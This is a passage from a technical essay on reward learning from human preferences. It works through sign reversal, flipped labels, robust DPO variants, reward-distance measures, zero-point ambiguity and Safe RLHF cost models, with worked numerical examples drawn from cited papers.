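A person who opened the file would notice within a minute that the marked responses were full of robbery plans. This check needs few examples. Suppose a reviewer's judgements match 80% of the labels when read with the right polarity, and that disagreements are independent. If the reviewer checks 21 pairs and goes with the majority, the chance of getting the polarity wrong is about one in a thousand. The check works because the reviewer already believes that robbery plans are bad, so in Gorman and Armstrong's terms, the reviewer has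 supplied 21 labelled examples.

### Knowing what annotators were told

A defender of preference data can fairly reply that annotators differ from Alice because the developer told them what to report, so nobody has to guess why they clicked. This makes the planner partly known, which is a good reason to trust the direction of most preference datasets.

Using the labeling instruction to determine the objective's direction assumes that the instruction reached the person who trained the reward model, and that workers understood it and followed it rather than some other goal. These assumptions usually hold, but not always. Some of Anthropic's workers became confused when the company asked them to choose the *least* harmful response. When a conversation continues from the chosen response, a worker might also pick the one likely to lead to a more interesting next turn.

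Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested a formal version of this idea. They gave a program the rewards for some tasks, which it used to learn how a person plans and then to infer the rewards for other tasks. In annotation work, control questions with known answers play the same role as the tasks with known rewards. The approach assumes that people plan the same way in both sets of tasks, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption because people may have different habits for different tasks.

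The experiments used simulated people so that the researchers would know the true rewards. Each simulated person moved around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Of the twelve kinds of simulated person, one planned perfectly, five had a bias such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and the other six were noisy versions of these. The researchers gave the program 7,000 tasks with known rewards and had it infer the rewards for 1,000 more. An agent acting on the inferred rewards earned an average of 89.5% of the highest possible reward.

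### Assuming that people choose what they want

People may be biased, but they seldom aim for the opposite of what they want, which suggests another way to break the tie. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person's planning is close to optimal. In this version the program was given none of the rewards and had to learn the planner and the rewards together. They acknowledge that learning both leaves no way to tell a person who maximises r from one who minimises −r, and they credit the wider impossibility to Armstrong and Mindermann and to Paul Christiano's essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). To favour the sensible explanation, they first trained the program to imitate a perfect planner and then let it adapt to the observed behaviour.

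When the program started from a perfect planner, the rewards it inferred led to 86.4% of the highest possible reward on average, compared with 2.6% without that starting point. But a developer who judged the two programs by their predictions would have chosen the one without it, because it was better at predicting what people would do. For the simulated person who planned perfectly, it predicted 72.4% of moves in new grids correctly, compared with 63.6% for the program that started from a perfect planner.

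The experiment doesn't show that a program will learn −R without the assumption of near-optimal planning. An agent pursuing −R would head for the penalties and score well below zero. The 2.6% was also the same for all twelve kinds of simulated person, which suggests that the inferred rewards were unrelated to what any of them wanted. The assumption was essential for learning the reward at all, not only its sign.

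A positive β protects only against a complete reversal. Learning can still go badly when the assumed planner aims at the right goal but doesn't match how the person plans. When Shah and colleagues assumed perfect planning but the simulated person was noisy, the agent earned only 8.5% of the possible reward. Chan and colleagues found that treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy can be worse than keeping one's initial guess.

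For red-team data, the rule that "people choose what they want" gives the wrong answer because, taken literally, it implies that the workers wanted robbery plans. The instruction gives the right answer, so it should take precedence when the two conflict. One can keep the rule by saying that the workers wanted to do their job properly, but that depends on knowing what the job was.

Chan and colleagues also find that irrational behaviour can be more informative than rational behaviour if the observer models it correctly. In one of their examples, a far-sighted driver acts the same way whether or not she prefers high speeds, while a short-sighted driver's actions depend on the preference and so reveal it. A worker who reliably picks the worse response is a simpler case. If the developer knows that β is −1, the worker's clicks are exactly as informative as those of someone with β = 1.

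### Measuring how opposed two rewards are

"Opposite" has an exact meaning for reward functions, and researchers can measure how close two of them come to it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a measure called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first puts both rewards into a standard form. In tasks with many steps, a designer can add a bonus for entering a state and in effect take it back when the agent leaves, which changes the numbers but not the best behaviour. The standard form removes such additions. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a sample of situations and converts it into a distance:

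distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, and a correlation of 0 gives about 0.71. R and −R have a correlation of −1, so the distance between them is 1, the largest possible value. *STARC* (2023), a later framework for comparing rewards, notes that two rewards are at distance 0 under EPIC if they differ only by such additions and by *positive* scaling, such as multiplying by 10.

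Applied to the toy scoring rules for the bank-robbery request, with the three responses counted equally, the formula gives:

| Scoring rule | Correlation with the intended scores | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Zero point moved | 1 | 0 |
| Weight on substance reversed | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| Direction reversed | −1 | 1 |

The distance doesn't depend on where the scores' zero point is. Reversing a single feature weight gives an intermediate distance of 0.42, and multiplying that faulty rule by −1 would raise the distance to 0.91. In a real dataset with many requests, one would subtract each request's average score before computing the distance, because comparisons between responses to the same request don't determine that average.

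Gleave and colleagues tried the measure in a simulated maze where they knew the true reward. A reward learned from preference comparisons was at a distance of 0.07 from the true one, and a policy trained on it scored −5.57, close to the −5.19 of a policy trained on the true reward. A reward learned by one form of inverse reinforcement learning was at a distance of 0.78 to 0.93, depending on which situations the researchers sampled. A distance of 0.93 corresponds to a correlation of about −0.73, so this reward was closer to the opposite of the true one than to the true one, although nobody had flipped a sign. A new policy trained on it scored −30.7. But the policy learned alongside the reward scored −5.05, as good as any in the experiment, so looking only at that policy's behaviour would not have revealed the problem.

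A small distance between two rewards limits how much a policy can lose by following the wrong one, provided that the sampled situations include those the policy will reach. To show what happens otherwise, Gleave and colleagues built a reward that matched the true one except near one rarely visited spot, where it was higher than at the real goal. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.02 when measured on random movements, but a policy trained on it scored −30.4. The distance rose to 0.40 when measured on a mix of random and expert movements. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raises the related concern that EPIC's standard form relies on the learned reward's values in situations unlike those it was trained on, where they may be inaccurate.

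The measure also needs a reference reward that points the right way. If two reward models are at distance 1 from each other, one is reversed relative to the other, but the distance alone doesn't show which one points the right way. Gleave and colleagues note that a true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest grouping reward models trained with different methods or data, on the grounds that larger groups are more likely to be correct. This again assumes a reliable majority, and it has the same weakness. If ten teams train on copies of one file with inverted labels, their models will form the largest group.

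## Flipped labels: how many errors reverse a preference

A dataset can have the right polarity and still contain many flipped labels. A flipped label records the opposite of the annotator's considered judgement, whether through a careless click, a misread question or misleading wording. If flips are random, more than half of the labels must be wrong before a reward model learns the opposite preference. Far fewer are enough if the flips cluster on one kind of request or response.

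### From the true preference to the recorded one

Let p be the probability that an annotator, on reflection, prefers response A to response B. Let ε be the flip rate, the probability that the label is the reverse of that preference. The data can record a win for A in two ways. Either the annotator prefers A and the label is correct, with probability (1 − ε)p, or the annotator prefers B and the label is wrong, with probability ε(1 − p). Adding the two gives

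recorded rate = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

Suppose that 80% of people prefer the substantive safe answer to the refusal. At a flip rate of 30%, the safe answer wins 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the recorded comparisons, so the labels still favor it. At a flip rate of 60%, it wins only 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44%, and a reward model fitted to these labels ranks the refusal higher.

Rearranging the formula gives the tipping point:

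recorded rate − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

Flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies a majority's lead over 50% by 1 − 2ε. That factor is 0.4 at ε = 0.3, zero at ε = 0.5 and negative above that, however strong the true preference is. The last column of the table gives the score difference a reward model would learn if its training did not correct for the flips.

| Flip rate | Recorded wins for the safe answer | Learned score difference |
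|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 44% | −0.24 |

Flipped labels do damage well before they reverse a preference. At a flip rate of 30%, the learned difference between two responses is about a third of the true one, so the reward pulls the policy less strongly towards the safe answer. Clear preferences shrink the most, because no response can win more than 70% of the recorded comparisons, and so the learned difference can't exceed 0.85 even when everyone agrees. The developer also needs about nine times as many comparisons to be as sure which response people prefer as they would be without flips. At a flip rate of 45%, they need about 150 times as many.

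### Assuming that most labels are right

The recorded rate can't show which side of one half ε is on. Reversing the scores turns p into 1 − p. If ε becomes 1 − ε at the same time, the formula gives

ε(1 − p) + (1 − ε)p

which is the same rate as before. So a 62% majority for the safe answer fits a population in which 80% prefer it and 30% of the labels are wrong. It fits equally well if 20% prefer it and 70% of the labels are wrong. This is the planner ambiguity again, with flipped labels in place of a perverse planner. Anyone who reads the majority of labels as the majority preference is assuming that ε is below one half.

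Agreement between annotators gives some idea of the size of ε, but only with further assumptions. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites an agreement rate of about 73% among OpenAI's annotators. If every pair had a clear right answer and annotators erred independently, two annotators would agree when both were right or both were wrong. Then (1 − ε)² + ε² = 0.73, which makes ε about 16% or about 84%. The same agreement rate could also arise without any errors, if 84% of people preferred one response and 16% the other.

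The paper also cites an agreement rate of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. If the researchers were always right, the workers' flip rate would be about 37%, which is close to one half.

### When flips cluster

An average flip rate can hide a much higher one in part of the data. If a dataset has 9,000 comparisons about ordinary requests with a flip rate of 10%, and 1,000 about harmful requests with a flip rate of 70%, the overall flip rate is only 16%. The 70% rate could come from red-team batches whose labels nobody had inverted. If 80% of people prefer the better response in both groups, it wins 74% of the recorded comparisons about ordinary requests but only 38% of those about harmful ones. A reward model that can distinguish the two kinds of request will learn the right preference for ordinary requests and the opposite one for harmful requests.

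Flips can also depend on a property of the responses, such as length. Suppose all annotators prefer the more substantive response, which is the shorter one in 70% of pairs. If the labels for the other 30% are all flipped and the rest are correct, the shorter response is recorded as preferred in every pair. A reward model trained on these labels learns to reward shorter responses. The labels don't contradict one another, so checking for inconsistencies wouldn't reveal the errors.

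*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) describes the general case, in which errors fall exactly on the pairs where the true objective and another objective disagree. The labels then follow the other objective, even though most of them are correct.

### Reversing the labels that ten reward models reject

In an early attempt to find flipped labels, Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, each with the data in a different random order. For every pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score and averaged the difference across the ten models. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, meaning that the rejected response scored higher even though the models had been trained on those labels. In one such pair, someone had asked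 how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen response was "That's a tough one", and the rejected response was a paragraph of sensible advice.

The researchers then sorted the pairs by this average, divided them into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each group. The models trained on the lowest two groups did worse than guessing on comparisons kept out of training. Reversing the labels in those two groups and training again improved the models, so those pairs contained useful information about preferences, but with the wrong sign.

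This result is partly built into the method. The lowest-ranked pairs are those whose labels contradict patterns in the rest of the data, so a model trained only on them will tend to contradict the rest too, whether the labels are mistakes or the honest views of a minority. Labels from GPT-4 provide a more independent check. They matched the original labels for 16.4% of the 500 lowest-ranked validation pairs, 54.4% of those with an average near zero and 95.6% of the 500 highest-ranked. But OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 on human preferences, so its labels may favour majority views too.

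Wang and colleagues also trained policies with the corrected reward models. When they reversed the lowest-ranked 10% of labels, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the resulting policy's answers to the baseline's for 66% of harmful prompts, and the baseline's for 10%. On helpfulness prompts, each policy won 20% of comparisons and the rest were ties. They suggest that labels for harmful prompts may be noisier. If so, the average flip rate understates how often labels are flipped on the requests where a reversed preference would do the most harm.

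The uncorrected model did better than the corrected models on the original validation labels, so a developer choosing by held-out accuracy would not have picked a corrected one. Wang and colleagues attribute this result to overfitting to the noise. If the validation labels contain the same kinds of errors as the training labels, reproducing those errors raises a model's measured accuracy.

### Training methods that allow for flips

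Later methods try to correct for flips during training. Most build on DPO, which trains the policy directly on preference pairs. Let p now be the probability of the recorded choice under the policy's implied scores. Plain DPO pushes the policy towards the chosen response with strength 1 − p, so it pushes hardest on the labels where p is lowest, and these may well be the flipped ones.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares several corrections for flipped labels. Conservative DPO (cDPO) subtracts the flip rate, ε, from the weight each preference pair gets in the gradient. Robust DPO (rDPO) instead adds ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.75 at a flip rate of 30% and 4.5 at 45%, and grows without limit as the rate approaches 50%. Both methods apply a single flip rate to the whole dataset, so neither can correct a cluster of errors.

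The paper's own method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), estimates a separate ε for each comparison. The estimate comes from the length of the responses, how improbable they are under the policy, and the difference between their scores. Putting this ε into the flip-rate formula changes the strength of the push to

(1 − 2ε)p(1 − p) / [(1 − 2ε)p + ε]

For p = 0.8, plain DPO pushes with a strength of 0.2. FA-DPO pushes with a strength of 0.10 if ε is 0.3, not at all if ε is 0.5, and with −0.07 if ε is 0.6. When the strength is negative, training favours the response recorded as rejected.

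To test the method, Xu and colleagues flipped labels in UltraFeedback, a public dataset of comparisons judged by AI. They chose which labels to flip using a formula based on features like those above. They then trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, and measured how often its implied scores ranked pairs correctly in a test set without added flips.

| Flip rate | DPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
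| 0% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

With 40% of labels flipped, plain DPO did little better than chance and rDPO slightly worse, while FA-DPO's performance barely dropped. The test suits FA-DPO, though, because the artificial flips followed the same type of formula that the method fits, and annotators' real errors may not. Xu and colleagues did make the task harder by letting FA-DPO use only the length features.

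The paper's guarantees also depend on each other. The policy converges to the right preferences if the estimated flip rates are accurate, and the estimated flip rates converge if the policy's preferences are accurate. Using a separate flip rate ε for each comparison doesn't remove the basic ambiguity, since replacing every ε with 1 − ε and reversing every score fits the labels equally well.

Luo and colleagues address this ambiguity explicitly. Their method, RW-DPO, gives each comparison a weight w that plays the role of 1 − ε. At w = 1 training uses the label as given, at w = ½ it ignores the label, and at w = 0 it reverses it. The method starts from an ordinary DPO fit and penalizes every weight below 1, so explanations that reverse fewer labels incur a smaller penalty. This penalty builds the assumption that most labels are right into the training objective.

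No method can reliably identify a flipped label when the two responses are close, because the label could also be an honest minority view. Luo and colleagues prove this for the favourable case in which the size of the true score difference, d, is known. If flipped and correct labels are equally common, the best possible test misclassifies a label with probability 1/(1 + e^d). The error is about 5% when the scores differ by three points, but 20% when they differ by about 1.4 points, at which four people in five prefer the same response.

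### Random flips and flips tied to a feature

Luo and colleagues also ran simulations with a known true objective, which gave a weight to each of the 10 or 50 numerical features in a comparison. They measured the angle between the learned weights and the true ones. At 0° every weight has the right sign and relative size, at 90° the two sets of weights are unrelated, and at 180° the learned objective is the opposite of the true one. They call this the direction of the preference, and it is a finer measure than the choice between R and −R.

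They first flipped 10% to 40% of the labels at random. Plain DPO's average error was about 22°, compared with 9° when all labels were correct, and no correction reduced it by more than one degree. Random flips made the estimates noisier and the weights too small, but did not push the estimates towards any particular wrong objective. The corrections mainly restored the size of the weights.

Next, the researchers made flips more likely for comparisons with a high value of a feature that had nothing to do with the true preference. When the features had symmetric distributions, the results resembled those for random flips. When the distributions were skewed, with many small values and a few very large ones, the errors were these:

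| Flip rate | Correct labels | DPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9° | 16° | 14° |
| 20% | 9° | 24° | 22° |
| 30% | 9° | 37° | 36° |
| 40% | 9° | 58° | 59° |

Luo and colleagues conclude that no method recovers the direction at 40%, where every method they tried was off by 58° or 59°. The learned weights still point more towards the true objective than away from it, so this is not a reversal. But if the features were spread evenly in all directions, an error of 58° would put about a third of pairs in the wrong order.

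The methods failed even though the researchers had tuned them using correct labels for a fifth of the comparisons. A developer with that many trusted labels would probably do better to fit the reward to them alone. The trusted set is a quarter the size of the training set, and error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so the error should be about 18°, twice the 9° found when the training labels were correct.

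Random noise is easier for reward models to tolerate. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), corrupting 25% of the labels at random lowered a reward model's average accuracy on a standard benchmark from 84.3% to 80.4%. Its accuracy on safety comparisons stayed at or above 74% at every noise level below 100%, including 75%. If corrupting a label meant reversing it, 75% corruption should have reversed the ranking. The result makes more sense if a corrupted label is a random one, which is often right by chance, so a "noise level" in one paper may not be comparable with a flip rate in another. The result doesn't conflict with Wang and colleagues' suggestion that harm labels are noisier, because the experiment spread noise evenly and didn't test errors concentrated on safety.

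Luo and colleagues' language-model experiment also used only random flips, at rates up to 30%. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 19,852 comparisons and used a reward model to compare its answers with those of a model trained by plain DPO on the unflipped labels. With 30% of the labels flipped, the model trained by DPO won 34.5% of the time and the model trained by RW-DPO won 55.1%.

RW-DPO also won 52.8% of the time when the researchers had flipped no labels, so correcting their flips can't explain its whole advantage. At the 30% flip rate, it flagged about 30% of the flipped labels, and only half of its flags were right. PLC-DPO, a rival method, won 54.0% of the time, although its corrections landed on flipped labels no more often than chance. A high win rate is therefore weak evidence that a method has identified the flipped labels.

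### Testing a reward model on trusted pairs

A more direct safeguard is to collect a few comparisons whose labels the developer trusts, for example because several people who know the criteria have discussed each one. The developer leaves these pairs out of training, then counts how often the finished reward model scores the better response higher. If it does so for most pairs, the developer accepts the model's direction.

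This test can misclassify a reward model as reversed if, by chance, the model gets fewer than half the pairs right. A model that is right on 70% of such pairs in the long run will get five or fewer right out of 11 pairs 7.8% of the time, and 12 or fewer right out of 25 pairs 1.7% of the time. The table also includes a weaker and a stronger model.

| Long-run accuracy | Wrong verdict on 11 pairs | Wrong verdict on 25 pairs |
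|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25% | 15% |
| 70% | 7.8% | 1.7% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 0.04% |

By symmetry, a model that is right 30% of the time passes the 25-pair test 1.7% of the time. A larger majority is also stronger evidence. If a model's accuracy is either 70% or 30%, and both are equally likely beforehand, then six right out of 11 favours 70% by odds of 2.3 to 1, while nine right out of 11 favours it by 377 to 1.

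Giving the reward model trusted pairs as examples in its input, instead of using them as a test, does not guarantee that it scores in the right direction. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that receive a user's past comparisons and should adapt to that user's taste. When the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected labels in these examples, so that they described a user with the opposite preferences, 86% of the previously correct predictions stayed the same. Including the examples greatly improved accuracy in training, so the models did use them, but they seem to have relied on the content and made little use of the labels.

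Even a large test can miss a reversal if it mixes different kinds of prompt. In the earlier dataset, harmful requests made up a tenth of the comparisons and had a flip rate of 70%. If the resulting reward model is right on 70% of ordinary requests and 30% of harmful ones, its overall accuracy is 66%, and it passes a test on 25 randomly drawn pairs about 95% of the time. A separate test on 25 harmful requests would detect the reversal 98% of the time.

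The same applies to properties of the responses. The reward model that learned "shorter is better" is right on 70% of all pairs, so it passes the 25-pair test as easily as a sound but imperfect model. But it is wrong on every pair where the more substantive response is longer. A developer who suspects that length influenced the annotators should test those pairs separately.

More tests also produce more false alarms. With 20 kinds of prompt and 25 pairs for each, a reward model that is right 70% of the time on every kind has a 30% chance of failing at least one test. With 11 pairs for each, the chance is 80%. A failed test is a reason to collect more trusted pairs of that kind before reversing any labels. A reversal tied to a feature that nobody tested can still go unnoticed.

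## The zero point: where bad ends and good begins

A reward model can rank every trusted pair correctly wherever its zero lies. Comparisons test only the differences between scores, so they can't reveal whether ten points have been added to every score. This is harmless for a chat model that gives exactly one reply to each request. The zero point matters when a system controls how long it keeps going, when its designers set a limit such as "cost at most zero", and when someone has to decide whether to act at all.

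### Why an added constant drops out

Add the same constant c to the score of every response to one request. The Bradley–Terry probability becomes

σ([r(A) + c] − [r(B) + c]) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

which is what it was before. The constant can even differ between requests, because annotators compare responses to the same request. A developer could add ten points to all answers about bank robbery and subtract three from all answers about cooking, and every recorded choice would remain exactly as probable.

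The best policy stays the same too. With the KL penalty, and with the sum running over all possible responses y′, it is

π(y) = ρ(y)·e^((r(y) + c)/β) / Σ ρ(y′)·e^((r(y′) + c)/β)

The factor e^(c/β) appears in the numerator and in every term of the sum, so it cancels. With β = 1, adding ten points to the reward of each of the three responses to the bank-robbery request makes their weights about 22,000 times larger but does not change the percentages.

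*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a general test for whether this kind of freedom is harmful. Even unlimited data are usually consistent with several reward functions, which is acceptable if all of them lead to the same result in the developer's intended application. Training a model to give one reply per request passes this test, but other applications fail it.

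### When the agent controls the length

In a hypothetical maze, an agent loses 0.1 for every step and earns 1 for reaching the goal. The episode ends at the goal or after 100 steps. An agent that reaches the goal in five steps gets a total reward of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and one that wanders until time runs out gets −10. We then add a constant to the reward for every step.

| Added to every step | Total for reaching the goal in 5 steps | Total for wandering 100 steps |
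|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −10 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 10 |

If annotators only compare clips of equal length, say five steps each, adding 0.2 per step raises both totals by one point and changes no comparison. An agent trained on the rewards in the last row does best by staying away from the goal for as long as it can, even though those rewards fit the preference data just as well as rewards that favor reaching the goal quickly.

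Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) show in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that this can happen in any task where runs from the same starting point can differ in length, which includes most tasks that end on success or failure. In their example, an agent moves through a grid and receives a reward of −1 for each step. Changing that reward to +1 makes the agent avoid the goal instead of trying to reach it. In their experiments, the usual method performed catastrophically on such tasks until they added a stopgap. They suspect that this problem partly explains why researchers so often force every episode to have the same length.

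A shift in the other direction makes an agent stop too soon. In the delivery game that Knox and colleagues built for their human annotators, an ordinary step gives a reward of −1, reaching the destination gives +50, and running into a sheep gives −50 and ends the game. If the destination is 20 steps away and a sheep is next to the agent, completing the delivery gives a total reward of 31, so the agent should walk around the sheep. Subtracting 5 from every step's reward lowers that total to −69, while hitting the sheep immediately gives −55, so hitting the sheep becomes the best policy.

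Ordinary RLHF for chat models avoids this problem. In the setup that Dai and colleagues describe, the reward model gives zero to every token (a word or piece of a word) except the last, which receives the score for the whole response. An added constant therefore counts once per response, regardless of length. If a developer instead gave a learned reward to each token, an added constant would reward longer responses if it were positive and penalize them if it were negative.

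Knox and colleagues suggest that annotators judge a clip by its regret, rather than by the sum of its rewards as is usually assumed. Regret is how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best available behaviour, including what it makes possible later. In the maze, suppose one clip shows the agent entering the goal on its fifth step and another shows it turning away. Under the original reward, entering has no regret, while turning away wastes two steps and has a regret of 0.2. With 0.2 added per step, entering the goal gives up more than eight points of future reward, so people judging by regret would prefer the clip in which the agent turns away. If people do judge this way, their choices distinguish the two rewards.

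Knox and colleagues prove that a reward whose best policies are the right ones can always be recovered from unlimited regret-based preferences. Regret also predicted their human annotators' choices better than summed reward did. The result depends on annotators being able to recognise good play, which becomes less likely as tasks get harder.

### What each kind of comparison determines

A simpler way to detect the shift in the maze is to show people runs of different lengths. Someone comparing the five-step run with the 100-step run will prefer the short one if each step has a negative reward. Which aspects of the reward remain undetermined thus depends on what people are allowed to compare, and Skalse and colleagues worked this out for several cases. They assume unlimited data and, for noisy choices, a Bradley–Terry rule with a known, positive β, which fixes the direction of the reward in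 advance.

In the most generous case, people compare fragments of behaviour of any length, including an empty fragment in which nothing happens. Such comparisons determine the reward of every possible step exactly. The empty fragment explains why. Its total is a sum with no terms, which is zero under every reward function, so adding a constant to each step can't move it. The chance that someone prefers a single step with reward R to the empty fragment is

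P(step over nothing) = σ(β(R − 0)) = σ(βR)

When a step is compared with doing nothing, a 50% preference means its reward is exactly zero. With β = 1, a maze step worth −0.1 is preferred to doing nothing 47.5% of the time, and after the shift of 0.2 it is preferred 52.5% of the time. The difference is small, but enough data would reveal it. Choices by a person who always picks the better option also fix the zero, since each one shows whether a step is better or worse than doing nothing. But as with any error-free choices, they don't reveal the size of the rewards.

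If people compare only complete runs from a starting state, their choices leave one constant in the runs' total reward undetermined. EPIC's standard form removes bonuses that an agent gains on entering a state and loses on leaving it. Over a complete run, these bonuses cancel except for an amount that depends on the starting state. Skalse and colleagues prove that the comparisons determine the reward except for bonuses of this kind that leave the same amount for every starting state. Adding such bonuses changes every run's total equally, so the ranking of runs and the best policy stay the same.

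| What people compare | What stays open |
|---|---|
| Fragments of any length, including an empty one | Only the rewards of steps that can't happen |
| Complete runs, with noisy choices | One constant added to every run's total |
| Complete runs, with error-free choices | That constant, the scale of the rewards, and possibly more |
| Gambles over complete runs | That constant and the scale |
| Clips of one fixed length | A constant added to every step |

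For runs, the table leaves out bonuses that cancel along the way and rewards of steps an agent can never reach. The last row gives the result of Knox and colleagues.

Adding a constant to every run's total doesn't change which run is best, so it matters only when an agent is deciding whether to start one. If the best run is worth 0.5, the agent should enter the maze rather than stay outside and get zero. But if the data fit a value of −3 equally well, we can't tell from them whether it should enter.

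Chat data leave the reward even less determined. The theorem on complete runs leaves only one constant free because it allows comparisons between runs from different starting positions. Annotators of chat data rarely compare answers to different requests, such as one about robbery and one about cooking, so each request keeps its own constant. The equivalent of the empty fragment would be no reply at all, and a developer could ask annotators whether a given reply is better than none. However, the theorem assumes that everyone agrees on what "nothing" is worth, and one annotator may picture a user who is no worse off while another pictures a user who asks someone else.

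Skalse and colleagues also warn that these results are exact only if choices follow the assumed noise rule precisely. Real annotators don't follow it precisely, and real datasets are finite.

### A borderline response with a cost of zero

Dai and colleagues wanted a cost model with a meaningful zero, because they planned to train a policy under a limit on harm. They imagined a response exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and gave it a cost of 0. Nobody has to write this response. The annotators' safety labels place every other response on one side of it.

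For each pair in the harm data, with y_w as the more harmful response, the training program minimises the sum of three terms:

- −log σ(C(y_w) − C(y_l))
- −log σ(s_w·C(y_w))
- −log σ(s_l·C(y_l))

The top line is the Bradley–Terry loss with cost C in place of reward, which pushes the more harmful response's cost above the other's. The lower two lines use the safety label as a harm sign s, +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless. The term is −log σ(C) for a harmful response, which is small when the cost is well above zero, and −log σ(−C) for a harmless one, which is small when the cost is well below zero.

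These label terms are also comparisons. The Bradley–Terry probability that a response counts as more harmful than the borderline one is σ(C − 0), or σ(C). A "harmful" label therefore works like a win over the borderline response, and a "harmless" label works like a loss. Like the empty fragment, the borderline response fixes the zero point, because its score is zero by definition and doesn't change when the other scores shift.

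Suppose a cost model gives the robbery plan a cost of 2 and the refusal a cost of −1. A second model gives every response a cost three points higher than the first model does.

| Term in the loss | Costs of 2 and −1 | Costs of 5 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking: the plan is more harmful | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Label: the plan is harmful | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Label: the refusal is harmless | 0.31 | 2.13 |

The ranking doesn't distinguish the two models, but the label on the refusal does, making the second model's loss more than four times as large. Rankings are still needed when both responses are unsafe, because both get the same label and only the ranking shows which does less harm.

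The border between harmful and harmless responses depends on the annotation guidelines. Dai and colleagues used 14 categories of harm, one of which covers controversial topics and politics. A team with a looser rule would label the same responses differently and get a cost model with a different zero, even if the rankings were identical.

A model's scores can have a definite zero that doesn't separate good responses from bad ones. In two of their three rounds, Dai and colleagues also added a small penalty on the square of every score, in both the reward model and the cost model, to make training more stable. This penalty alone would single out the constant that keeps the scores small. But it pulls zero towards the typical response in the data, whether that response is good or dreadful, so only the labels connect zero with a judgement somebody made.

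The cost models were more accurate at placing responses on the correct side of zero than at ranking pairs. Across the three rounds, they placed 85% to 96% of test responses correctly and ranked 74% to 76% of pairs correctly. In the later rounds, they put about one response in seven on the wrong side.

### What the constraint adds

A developer could combine the reward and cost models with a fixed weight, as r − νC, and would not need a zero point for cost. Suppose one policy has an average reward of 3 and an average cost of +1, and a more cautious one has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. With ν = 2, the cautious policy scores 3 and the other scores 1. Subtracting two from every cost raises the scores to 7 and 5, so the ranking stays the same. Under the rule "maximise reward, with an average cost of at most zero", the same subtraction changes the result. The rule first selects the cautious policy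 because the other exceeds the cost limit. After the subtraction, both are within the limit, so the rule selects the riskier policy for its higher reward.

Dai and colleagues set a limit on average cost and had training adjust λ, the weight on cost, to enforce it. While the average cost is above the limit, λ grows and the policy focuses on reducing harm. Once the average falls below the limit, λ shrinks and helpfulness counts for more. The zero point determines when that switch happens. They set the limit at 0 in the first round and at −3 in the other two, so the later rounds required a margin of safety on average. Crowdworkers flagged 53.08% of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's.

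It is hard to say how much of this is due to the labels. In an ablation that removed the rankings, Dai and colleagues trained a policy on the raw output of a safety classifier. They report that this reduced harm much less efficiently than using the full cost model. Removing the labels instead also removes the basis for adjusting λ, which leaves the fixed-weight formula. With that formula, they tried seven values of ν from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high values improved one quality at the expense of the other, and even the moderate values of 1 and 2 did worse than the full method.

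The full method has both a labelled zero and a weight that adapts during training, so the comparison with fixed weights supports the combination but doesn't isolate the benefit of the labelled zero. The win rates are based on GPT-4's judgments, so the ranking of the methods depends partly on its preferences.

### Ranking two harmless responses

The ranking term applies even when both responses are harmless, so one of them must still receive a higher cost. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue that this can move an acceptable response to the harmful side of zero. They call this a structural flaw that gets worse as the number of responses grows.

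One response can have a higher cost than another and still have a negative cost. For two safe responses, costs of −3 and −1 fit both the ranking and the labels. The objection therefore depends on the rankings outweighing the labels, and Pandit and colleagues offer a small calculation to show that they do. One safe response has a fixed cost of −0.9, and annotators consistently judge a second safe response to be slightly more harmful. K responses form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so the example sets that many rankings against K labels. At K = 5 there are two rankings for each label, and the best cost for the second response is about +0.1, which counts as unsafe.

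But Dai and colleagues' loss counts labels differently. Each pair adds two label terms, one for each response, so five responses make ten pairs and 20 label terms rather than five. Each ranking that pushes the second response's cost up comes with a label term that pushes it down, so the best cost is −0.45, halfway between the safer response's cost and zero. It stays below zero for any number of comparisons, provided that the safer responses' costs are below zero. So the calculation doesn't establish a structural flaw in this loss, although it would apply to a developer who used each label only once.

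A further calculation in the paper uses the safe response as y_w, but in the Safe RLHF data y_w is the more harmful response. This swap makes the loss appear to penalise a cost model that has ranked the pair correctly. With the responses in the correct positions, the ranking term for the same costs is 0.03 instead of 3.55.

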